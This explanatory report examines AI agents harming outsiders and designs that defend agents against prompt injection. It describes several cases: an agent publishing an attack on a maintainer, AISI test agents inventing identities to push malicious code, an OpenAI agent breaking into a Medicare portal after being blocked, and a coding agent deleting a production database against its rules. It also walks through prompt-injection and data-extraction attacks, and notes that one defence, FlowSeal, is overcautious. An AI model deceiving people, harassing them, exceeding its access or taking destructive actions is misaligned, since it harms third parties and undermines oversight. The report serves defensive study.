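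| The owner ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The owner is anonymous, apologised half-heartedly and could have made up the instruction file | The agent attacked nobody else, and there was little reason to expect the post to become famous |
| A person posed as an agent | 5% | Nobody had seen such an attack before, and one study estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook | The account worked at regular intervals through three nights |

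The activity record is good evidence that a program did most of the work, but it can't rule out a single short instruction from the owner. The 75% figure is the judgement of the person who was attacked, though he has also published the evidence against it. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) also lists the case as an allegation.

Even if the agent acted alone, it's unclear who made it so combative. Some lines in the file contain human-looking spelling mistakes, while others read like AI writing. The file included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the owner claims not to know when the lines about standing firm and free speech appeared.

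Shambaugh argues that the explanation matters little, because either someone has a tool that makes harassment easy or agents can harass people unprompted. That is reasonable from a target's point of view, but the explanation matters for choosing a defence. Requiring the owner's approval before publishing might have stopped an attack the owner didn't want, but it would not have stopped one the owner had ordered. The case shows that an attack like this is possible, but a single case can't show how often agents carry them out.

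The technology site Ars Technica then published an article about the attack that included quotations Shambaugh had never said. Its senior AI reporter had used an AI tool, which made them up. Ars withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and give the specific reason for the withdrawal, because readers might otherwise conclude, as some already had, that the attack itself had never happened. He still considers this an example of accountability working, because readers knew who had made the mistake and could press them to correct it, whereas they had nobody to press about the agent.

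### A government test that reached strangers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI agents can attack simulated computer networks. In July 2026, some of its agents acted against real people and organisations instead. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised.

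AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive, giving the agents open internet access and switching off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The agents' instructions did not forbid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. That mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents in other runs behaved the same way with all the information they needed.

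In the most serious case, the agent tried to get the maintainers of an open-source project to accept harmful code. It had apparently confused their project with its task. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve its work. According to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026), both maintainers also received emails from made-up people. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to post a supposedly independent review in support. The maintainer still refused the code.

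AISI found no resulting real-world harm, which is fair if harm means a compromised program or stolen data. But the maintainers had to deal with several fictitious people, and someone had to use an isolated machine to open the suspicious code safely. The agent briefly had access to that machine. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

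AISI's analysis so far is mixed on whether the agent understood that these people were real. The answer matters for predicting what the model would do elsewhere, but in either case a maintainer has to decide whether the second reviewer exists.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of AISI's 43 runs of the model, or about 21%, and Sol did so in one of 35, or about 3%. These rates are hard to apply elsewhere because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs weren't independent, since later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

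AISI says it had not anticipated the extent or severity of the behaviour. Willison considers it entirely unsurprising, given the open internet access and the disabled filters. Those conditions explain why the agents could attack real targets, but they explain less well why one agent invented people to win a stranger's trust. AISI says it had never seen that before. It can't say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions, and it reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

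As in Shambaugh's case, the isolation protected the people running the agents, not outsiders. AISI had separated the agents from its other systems, and none of them tried to break into those systems, but they could still reach the public internet.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. After an Australian health agency's site blocked its requests for certain data, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared this to scaling a fence.

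The agent reached unpublished statistics, internal file names, and parts of the portal's program files and settings. It also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* points out that the portal didn't contain information about individuals, which makes the claim fairly credible even though OpenAI was reporting on its own agent. Marles called the impact relatively minor.

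The delay was probably more serious than the loss of data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from nearly 100 pages of messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
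| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs, a search it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It then took another four weeks to tell the agency because, it said, it was checking the facts. Its email went to an inbox for tips from the public. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, acknowledged that staff checked this inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay,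 but for almost 12 weeks it had no way of knowing that its server had a weakness that anyone else could also have used.

The incident also had effects that a count of stolen records would miss. The researchers who normally use the portal lost access when the agency took it offline, and the public paid for an urgent review, a forensic investigation and the work of at least half a dozen government offices.

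OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the incident should not have happened and that the company's response had not been good enough. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors such tests in real time. Kwon said this let the company tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. An Anthropic official told the same hearing that Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

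That search is useful evidence that such intrusions are rare, but it covers one company's records and relies on its own account. A breach that nobody looks for may never be counted. Both companies told parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to report a breach, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

### Cheap to send, expensive to read

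Most of the harm to outsiders may be far less dramatic than this. A maintainer who rejects a poor pull request has still spent time reading it. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) describes this lost time as an externality, the economists' term for harm that falls on someone other than the person who caused it. "Slop" is slang for poor or useless AI-generated material.

An agent might produce a pull request for a few cents' worth of computing, while a reader might need 20 minutes to judge it. The closest thing to a measurement of the reader's time comes from Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*. They spent about 100 person-hours examining 326 rejected requests involving coding agents, or roughly 18 minutes each. But they were cataloguing reasons for failure, and a maintainer deciding whether to accept the code might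 spot a hopeless request in seconds or need hours for a subtle one. Twenty minutes is therefore a plausible estimate, not a known average.

Suppose someone wants an accepted contribution to list on their CV and values it at €20. Each request costs 5 cents to produce and one in 100 is accepted, so the sender spends €5 to get something worth €20 to them. If maintainers take 20 minutes to read each request, those 100 requests take them more than 33 hours. The sender doesn't pay for that time, so they have no financial reason to stop.

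Writing a plausible code change for an open-source project used to take enough knowledge and effort to limit the number of poor submissions. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI tools have weakened this limit, while the number of people who can review the code hasn't grown to match. It compares the result to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a computer so many requests that it can't serve anyone else. Contributors can have this effect without intending harm.

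AI-generated code can also take more rounds to review than human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds. Sometimes a maintainer asks for changes and the agent never responds. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) calls this an "attention tax", because the maintainer has written advice that nobody will use.

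### How large is the burden?

Much of the evidence about overworked maintainers is anecdotal. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* draws on 1,154 online posts from discussions in which developers used the phrase "AI slop". One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers, which at 20 minutes each would take every reviewer 100 minutes a day. Afroz and colleagues quote a mentor who felt that volunteers were "doing free work for robots". Such accounts are good evidence of what the problem is like, but people who aren't bothered by AI-generated code have little reason to join these discussions.

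In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop in the title or with a label. After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 requests from 76 projects. Maintainers rarely accepted these requests and typically closed them within three days.

The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and stayed near that level through July. Part of the rise may have come from maintainers using the label more often. Two projects had 42% of all such requests, while half of the affected projects had fewer than five each.

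At 18 minutes each, the 335 requests from July would have taken about 100 hours to read across all 10,000 projects. That is little for so many projects, but it could still exhaust the few people who received most of the requests. The count is also a minimum, because it leaves out poor requests that maintainers closed without calling them slop and those left unread by maintainers who had stopped looking at the queue.

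Afroz and colleagues examined over 2 million pull requests and issues (reports of bugs or ideas) from 294 widely used projects. They projected the trend from before 2025 forward and compared it with what happened. The number of pull requests rose in 2025, while the share that maintainers accepted fell. For people who contributed only once, the acceptance rate was 18.18% below the projection.

This is the best available evidence of the total burden, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because other changes in 2025 could also have affected the numbers and there was no comparable group of projects unaffected by AI tools. Some of the extra requests were presumably good. Afroz and colleagues call the situation an "ecosystem-wide structural crisis", but these results don't support so strong a claim. Some projects are clearly in serious trouble, but combined figures for 294 projects can't show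 how many.

Neither count separates autonomous agents from people who paste in code from a chatbot. Only 14% of the authors in Raskin and colleagues' sample disclosed that they had used AI. The difference may not matter much to a maintainer with a full queue, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the burden comes from agents.

### The newcomers and the useful warnings

A flood of poor pull requests can also harm people who never sent one. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of the policies of popular open-source projects, found that maintainers most often respond by closing requests, blocking users and banning autonomous agents. It warns that such measures may put off legitimate contributors. One mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues said a group had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years.

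The drop in accepted work from one-time contributors may partly reflect this. Some of them probably sent worse code than newcomers used to, but others may have sent good code to maintainers who had become more suspicious. A student who never used the agents that caused this suspicion could have a first contribution rejected for looking like AI, with no easy way to prove who wrote it.

Poor reports can also hide useful ones. The maintainers of cURL, a program for transferring data, used to pay people who found security flaws in it. Afroz and colleagues report that about one report in six was valid until AI-generated reports lowered the rate to one in 20 or 30, so the maintainers had to read three to five times as many reports to find each real flaw. In January 2026, they ended the payments after six years. The Linux kernel's developers have redirected duplicate AI-generated reports away from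 their private security list. If a serious warning arrives among hundreds of false ones, everyone who uses the software may wait longer for the fix.

Unsolicited email also takes up other people's time. If one sentence from Ana leads her assistant to write to 40 of her clients' customers about small discrepancies, and each customer spends ten minutes looking up an invoice, together they lose almost seven hours, even if every email is polite and correct. The evidence on such mail is much weaker than the evidence on pull requests. It consists of individual cases, such as the emails from AISI's agents to the two maintainers and the warning that Ash sent to all its contacts. These cases show that agents can send unwanted mail, but not how much of it people receive.

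### Errors that stay in the record

The false quotations in Ars Technica could have remained in the record if Shambaugh hadn't been able to recognise them. Courts have had the same problem with ordinary chatbots rather than autonomous agents. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline, the passenger's lawyers submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined the passenger's lawyers $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

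Government reports can contain such errors too. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained references to nonexistent publications and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The report was about the system for penalising people on welfare, so decisions based on it could have affected them.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases involving material that AI made up. It had hundreds of entries by the end of 2025. But the database can include only errors that someone noticed, and it doesn't show what share of court filings contain them or how much time opposing lawyers and judges spend looking for sources that don't exist.

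An agent can also pick up an error from a public record and pass it on. If an assistant searches the web and finds an invented citation in an official report, the citation enters its prompt and can seem as authoritative as the report. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* cites an experiment in which repeatedly training models on earlier models' output caused irreversible defects. The experiment shows a possible long-term effect, but it doesn't show that today's errors have damaged a current model. The more immediate risk is that someone relies on what an assistant finds. An employer's assistant could find the agent's attack on Shambaugh, miss his reply, and summarise the attack for someone deciding whether to hire him.

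## Which designs prevent a leak even when the model is fooled?

Some researchers design agents on the assumption that an attacker will fool the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) bases this approach on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger an action that could harm the system or its surroundings. The model can't guarantee this, so the software around it has to. The principle also covers the agent's answers, because a link in an answer can carry data out, as it did in EchoLeak.

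It is hard to apply to Ana's request because the supplier's email is the reason for the reply. The assistant has to use what the email says without letting its contents determine which papers leave Ana's folder.

### Six patterns for limiting a fooled model

In the *action selector* pattern, the model only picks from a list of actions that a developer wrote in advance, and it never sees what they return. Ana could set up such an assistant to send clients a link to their latest invoice or a blank expenses form. Instructions hidden in the files those actions use can't influence the model, because it never reads them. But the assistant can only do what is on the list, and the developer has to do most of the work beforehand.

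The *plan then execute* design allows more. Before the model reads anything untrusted, it writes a fixed list of tool calls. If Ana asks it to send today's appointments to a colleague, the plan is to read the calendar and then send an email to the colleague's address. A stranger's calendar invitation can't add another step, but it can change what the email says. The agent can't change the plan when it finds something unexpected. A fixed list offers little protection if the tools on it are powerful. For example, an agent whose plan is only to find and move files could still be tricked into moving confidential ones to a public drive.

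*Map-reduce* suits large sets of documents. To collect this month's invoices, the software starts a separate model for each file, gives it no tools, and lets it answer only whether the file is an invoice. Another step then gathers the matching files and sends them on. A malicious file could be wrongly included, but it can't affect how the software treats the others. In David C's recruitment example, hidden text in a CV could still raise that candidate's score, but it couldn't lower the other candidates' scores. The drawback is that no model processes the full text of two documents together, so none would detect that two invoices bill for the same delivery.

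Willison proposed the *dual model* pattern in 2023. A privileged model takes Ana's instructions and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the privileged model can pass on by name without seeing what they contain. This nearly follows the rule that a model should have only the privileges of the party whose text it is processing. However, the privileged model has to plan without knowing what the documents say.

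*Code then execute* extends this by having the privileged model write a whole program, which can call tools and quarantined models. The privileged model has to plan for everything the program will need.

*Context minimisation* protects against a user who tries to manipulate the model. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text telling it to give a large discount. The software turns the question into a database query, then deletes the question, including the added text, before the model writes its answer. The answer may miss a detail that the customer mentioned but the query left out.

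Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that fixing the plan makes a mail and calendar assistant only slightly less useful, because strangers' messages should rarely decide which actions it takes. But one of their own examples shows how little a fixed plan may protect. A user asks the assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants, which is almost exactly what Ana asks. The plan is to search the mailbox and answer the sender. If the sender is an attacker, they can use the email to steer the search towards sensitive material and get the assistant to hide it in the reply as invisible characters. The assistant still follows the planned steps and replies to the person Ana chose. Partly for this reason, they recommend combining patterns.

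### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but broadens the last element, so it covers deleting a client's files as well as sending them out.

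Ana's assistant has all three properties. She could remove one completely, as with the trifecta, but the rule also accepts partial limits. The assistant could read mail only from senders she trusts, or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after she has checked the draft. An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. It could look up a tax rule on the web, then lose every outgoing channel before it opens a client's file.

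Each of these choices has weak points. A trusted sender can forward an untrusted document, as when the bakery sends Ana a supplier's PDF. A new session starts free of untrusted text only if the software doesn't load notes that an earlier session saved from a stranger's email.

The rule also does little to protect outsiders from an agent that has no private data. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had only A and C, so it seems to have satisfied the rule. Meta acknowledges that the rule isn't enough to protect against spam, agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

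### Calculating who may read a draft

The Rule of Two treats all private data alike, even though the bakery's accounts may be sent to the bakery but not to its supplier. Information-flow control can distinguish the two cases. The software labels each piece of data, works out the labels of anything made from it, and checks them before a tool call. Dorothy Denning described the mathematics in 1976.

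Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for who may read a piece of data and another for how far to trust it. When an agent combines two sources, only people who may read both sources may read the result. The permitted readers are therefore the intersection of the two sets. For a draft that uses the bakery's accounts and the supplier's email, this gives

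{Ana, bakery} ∩ {Ana, supplier} = {Ana}.

The software may send the draft only if every recipient is in that set. The supplier isn't, so the draft can't go out until Ana releases it.

To track trust, the system instead takes the union of the two sources' possible writers, because any of them could have influenced the result. In the simpler version that Costa and colleagues tested, data is either trusted or untrusted, and one untrusted source makes the result untrusted.

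| Item | Who may read it | Who may have influenced it | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery's accounts | Ana, bakery | Ana, bakery | Trusted |
| Supplier's email | Ana, supplier | Supplier | Untrusted |
| Draft made from both | Ana | Ana, bakery, supplier | Untrusted |

The calculation doesn't depend on detecting an attack, so it also catches accidents. If the assistant mixes the bakery's figures with a florist's, the draft can't go to either client. It would also have stopped the friendly reply that mentioned the bakery's loss.

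However, the calculation doesn't account for how much a reply reveals. A reply that says only "We will pay on Friday" gets the same label as one that quotes the accounts, because the payment date came from the bakery's file. Almost every useful answer to a supplier would therefore need a release.

Costa and colleagues describe two conditions for a tool call that sends data: the decision to make the call comes from trusted sources, and every recipient is allowed to read the data. A strict policy requires both. The policy in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires only one. Under that policy, Ana's request for a reply could be enough to release the bakery's figures, because the decision to send came from her.

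Costa and colleagues reason that a disclosure can be assumed to be intentional if it was decided in a trusted context. That assumption is sensible when Ana tells the assistant to send a particular file, but much less convincing when she asks for a reply and a model chooses what to include. The looser policy stops a stranger from choosing where the data goes, but it may not stop Ana's assistant from telling the supplier about the bakery's loss.

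### How CaMeL and FIDES run a task

CaMeL, which researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, uses the code-then-execute pattern. *CapLite* (2026), which tests it against other defences, lists its parts as an interpreter, a privileged model, a quarantined model and a set of security policies. They might handle Ana's request like this:

1. The privileged model sees her request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program that finds the supplier's latest email, extracts the invoice number, looks up the payment date and sends a reply to the address in Ana's contacts.
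2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program reaches the email, the quarantined model reads it and returns the invoice number. The privileged model never sees the email or the number.
4. Before the program sends the reply, the interpreter checks the call against the security policy.

A planted instruction to attach bank statements would reach only the quarantined model, which can't attach anything. But the program can't adapt, so it will still look for an invoice number even if the supplier's email turns out to be about a damaged delivery.

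The privileged model also has to know the exact format of each tool's results before it sees any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, had to add these formats to the tool descriptions to make the system reasonably useful. The paper calls this a modest, one-time job. That is a fair description for a fixed set of tools, but Ana would depend on several companies to document their connectors properly.

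FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. When a tool returns an email, FIDES compares the label of each part with the label of the conversation so far. It shows the model the trusted parts, such as a sender's address that the mail servers have verified, and hides the untrusted text in variables.

In FIDES, the model can pass a variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable and read the text, but from then on FIDES treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks consequential actions. CaMeL's planner can't open variables. FIDES's policy engine, an ordinary program, checks the labels before every tool call, so a fooled model can request a forbidden call but can't carry it out.

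Costa and colleagues also describe an intermediate option, in which the model can ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A policy may let the model read the answer and still act, because a single "yes" can't contain an instruction. An attacker could still cause the wrong answer. The researchers left this feature out of their main tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

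### The cost in unfinished tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in AgentDojo's simulated settings with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent with no label checks. With the checks on, they counted no successful attacks against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The next table shows how many of the users' tasks each agent completed when not under attack. Its averages weight the four settings equally.

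| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel agency | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES is a better way to run the checks than adding them to an ordinary agent, except in the travel setting. Its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The overall loss of usefulness was 34 points with GPT-4o, though Costa and colleagues call it modest. The 6.3-point loss they report with o1 was measured with the checks switched off, so it doesn't include the loss from tasks that the checks would block.

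Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that such comparisons are unfair to flow control. In real products, an unprotected agent often needs a person's approval before each consequential action, but in the tests it can act freely. They counted how many approvals each agent would need for the tasks it completed. With the model o3-mini, an unprotected agent needed about 48. Label checks reduced this to 32 with no loss of completed tasks, and FIDES reduced it to 19. Without any approvals, the unprotected agent could finish 24% of the tasks and FIDES 50%.

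Their own system, Prudentia, raised this to 59% by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it could plan around them. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This saves time but concentrates the risk, because endorsing an email that contains a hidden instruction gives that instruction the same authority as the ten tasks.

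Protection can make an agent more useful under attack. On WASP, a test with simulated websites, Prudentia blocked every attack without asking for approval. With all four models, it completed at least as many tasks as an unprotected agent. Planted instructions often distracted the unprotected agent. But the user's tasks were very simple, such as upvoting a post, and the agent never needed to read untrusted text to decide what to do next.

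The overhead is less well documented. Costa and colleagues say that the quarantined model adds delay and uses more tokens, and that they haven't tried to make FIDES efficient. On WASP, Prudentia took about as many steps as the unprotected agent.

### When the attacker only asks questions

CaMeL and FIDES mainly address planted instructions. Shim and colleagues built FlowSeal to guard against people who get information out of an agent by asking for it in clever ways. In their main example, Jane's assistant has Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife, Emily, wants it.

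The researchers first attacked a defence that told the model to check identities and get Mark's consent whenever someone requested information. Emily could get round this by never appearing to request anything. In one attack, she shares a page of true and invented entries about Mark and asks the assistant to delete those that don't match its records. The assistant writes nothing private, but the remaining entries show Emily which ones were true. Against this defence, the attack leaked 75.6% of the sensitive items.

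FlowSeal keeps a register of sensitive records with their owners and permitted readers. A program intercepts every tool call and tracks which records the assistant has read. When the assistant tries to send a message, the program allows it if the recipient is approved and blocks it if the recipient is banned. For any other recipient, a separate model compares the message with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked".

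Of the designs here, FlowSeal's comes closest to giving an outsider a say in what is shared. The software must get permission from a protected record's owner before the assistant can share it, so Mark decides even though he isn't using the assistant. In the earlier label example, Ana could release the bakery's figures without asking the bakery.

FlowSeal cut the clean-up attack's success rate to 2.3%, and the leak rate was at most 3.3% in every simulated test. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the most useful of the defences based on instructions. Shim and colleagues don't give a figure for an unprotected agent. The average cost of a run rose from 9.2 to 10.9 cents, and the delay grew by 37%. Shim and colleagues measured these increases during attacks, when the assistant often had to rewrite blocked messages, so the increases may be smaller in ordinary use.

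Some of this safety comes from excessive caution. In a test where Mark was ready to agree and sharing was the right outcome, FlowSeal often didn't ask him. It shared the record in only 32.7% of cases, while the other defences shared it in at least 61%.

FlowSeal still depends on a model's judgement. Its mathematical proof allows that the checking model may wrongly answer "safe". When the researchers replaced that model with a rule that let every message through to unknown recipients, one of their attacks leaked 24.9% of the sensitive items. With a rule that blocked all such messages, the assistant completed none of the harmless tasks. The checker is harder to fool than the assistant because it doesn't see the conversation with Emily, but it doesn't provide a guarantee, as comparing labels does.

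FIDES's policy engine compares labels in ordinary code, so Shim and colleagues are wrong to claim that FIDES leaves all its enforcement to a language model. Their own system relies on other defences against prompt injection, so an agent like Ana's would need both kinds of protection.

### Where the guarantees stop

Flow control limits what an agent can do with a false statement, but the statement can still cause harm if the policy checks too little. Suppose Ana tells her assistant to pay the flour supplier, and a forged email says the supplier has changed its bank account. The decision to pay is trusted because it came from Ana, so if the policy checks only that decision, the money goes to the forger. The policy must also require the account number to come from a trusted source, which means a supplier that really has changed banks will have to wait for Ana to confirm the new account.

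The count of zero successful attacks against FIDES leaves out some such cases. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues removed them after a manual review. They excluded messages that the policy allowed and attacks that only altered text. These exclusions are reasonable in a test of whether the policy works, but someone who receives a message worded by an attacker may still act on it.

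Labels can be wrong. FIDES treats an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although someone may since have shared it more widely. Ana might mark the bakery's whole folder as trusted and forget that it contains suppliers' documents. In the FIDES tests, the researchers put an untrusted label on every field that the benchmark's attacks used, so no attack could come through a mislabeled field, which a real attacker would look for. The guarantees of all these systems also depend on the tools working as described, so they don't cover a malicious connector.

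Information can also escape through what the agent does. Suppose the assistant confirms payment at once when the bakery has enough money and waits when it doesn't. A supplier can learn about the bakery's finances from the delay, even if every email is harmless. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES doesn't stop such indirect flows. Stopping them would require forbidding almost any visible action after the agent had read something confidential, which they consider too restrictive.

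Another problem with a strict policy is that it requires many releases. If Ana's assistant drafts 30 replies to suppliers in a day, she may have to release nearly all of them, and people who get that many requests tend to stop reading them. Kolluri and colleagues decided against general permission to release confidential data because whether a disclosure is proper depends on the situation, which protects the bakery but adds to Ana's work. Labels also don't show what several releases reveal together. If Ana separately approves the two wage totals for the insurer, the insurer can work out Marek's salary from them.

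Finally, a policy may permit something harmful. If Ana asks the assistant to send payment reminders to all of a client's customers, including those who have already paid, the policy may allow every email because the labels are right. It may also allow an email with a payment date that the model invented, because a result takes its labels from its sources, and a false date produced from trusted files counts as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues accept that flow control can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks, and that it doesn't catch invented facts or misunderstood requests.

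### Can a general-purpose agent offer guarantees?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer meaningful and reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models. They advise developers to build agents for particular jobs instead, with clear boundaries between trusted and untrusted content. Three of them, Debenedetti, Fabian and Tramèr, also worked on CaMeL, so they take flow control seriously.

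Costa and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that hiding untrusted text and revealing it selectively lets an agent do more kinds of tasks securely, and that better models will use these tools more skilfully. The gains with o1 and the drop in approvals that Kolluri and colleagues measured both support this.

How much an agent can do under these designs depends on how often it must read untrusted text to decide what to do next. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by hand and found that 5% of the office tasks but 44% of the banking tasks require this. FIDES with GPT-4o completed only 59% of the office tasks, so a better model could in principle complete many more of them without weaker protection.

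A better model doesn't remove the difficulty in the other group. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked most of the resulting actions, as its designers intended. If Ana tells her assistant to do whatever the bakery's weekly email asks, the assistant's actions are supposed to depend on the email. The software can then only refuse or ask Ana to approve the action. If it asks, the bakery's protection depends on how carefully she reads the email.

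## How much protection do permissions, sandboxes and human approval give?

Ana can't easily add label checks to an assistant she buys, but she can limit what it opens, where it runs and what it does without asking her. Programmers used most of these measures long before language models existed. Many of them work even if nobody notices an attack, so they also limit the damage from honest mistakes.

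### Credentials that fit the task

Ana's request concerns one invoice from one client, so under least privilege the assistant would get a credential that opens only the bakery's folder and the supplier's email thread. If it then followed a stranger's planted instruction, it still could not open the other 11 clients' papers.

A short-lived credential limits how long it can be misused. If a token expires after an hour, a thief who finds a copy in a log a week later can't use it. But the expiry gives no protection during that hour, and an agent can take many actions in that time.

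Ana can also separate permission to read from permission to write. With read-only access to the bakery's bank account, the assistant can see whether a payment has gone out but can't make one. This prevents false payments and deleted records but not disclosure, because a model that has read a bank statement can pass it on through any other tool that can send data.

A service may not offer a permission narrow enough for the job, or the user may pick a broad one without realising it. Both complaints came up after an agent deleted a small company's data in April 2026.

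### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which its customers were using, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company's founder, Crane, gave a first-hand account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

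The agent was Cursor, a program for writing code, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the company's staging environment, a separate area for tests, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says he didn't know it could also delete storage. In nine seconds, a single request with this token deleted the live data and the backups in the same volume.

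The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive steps unless the user asked for them. Crane emphasizes the "confession" in which the agent later listed the rules it had broken. That confession is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain an action will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what produced the action. The token and the request are much better evidence, and Railway's account confirms both.

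The two accounts disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a token to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, down to a single project, but that the page for creating them didn't make the right choice obvious. Either way, a token for managing domain names gave access to everything in the account, and narrower tokens offer little protection if users can't find them.

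Railway also had a safeguard that would have helped, a 48-hour period to undo the deletion of a volume, but it covered only deletions made through the website. Deletions through the API, the interface for programs, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to the API. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway also recovered the lost data.

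The recovery came too late for that weekend's customers. When people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The people waiting for cars had no say in which tokens PocketOS kept on its computers, and most had probably never heard of the company.

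### Every credential within reach

An agent that can read files and run commands can use any password or access token it finds. It can therefore do whatever those credentials allow, even if Ana didn't mean to grant that access. If she keeps her banking password in a text file next to her clients' papers, she has in effect given the assistant access to her bank account.

Agents sometimes search for credentials even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which an agent hit a login error and searched through settings and configuration files for other tokens. Anthropic classes this as overeager behaviour, and the search looked like ordinary problem-solving.

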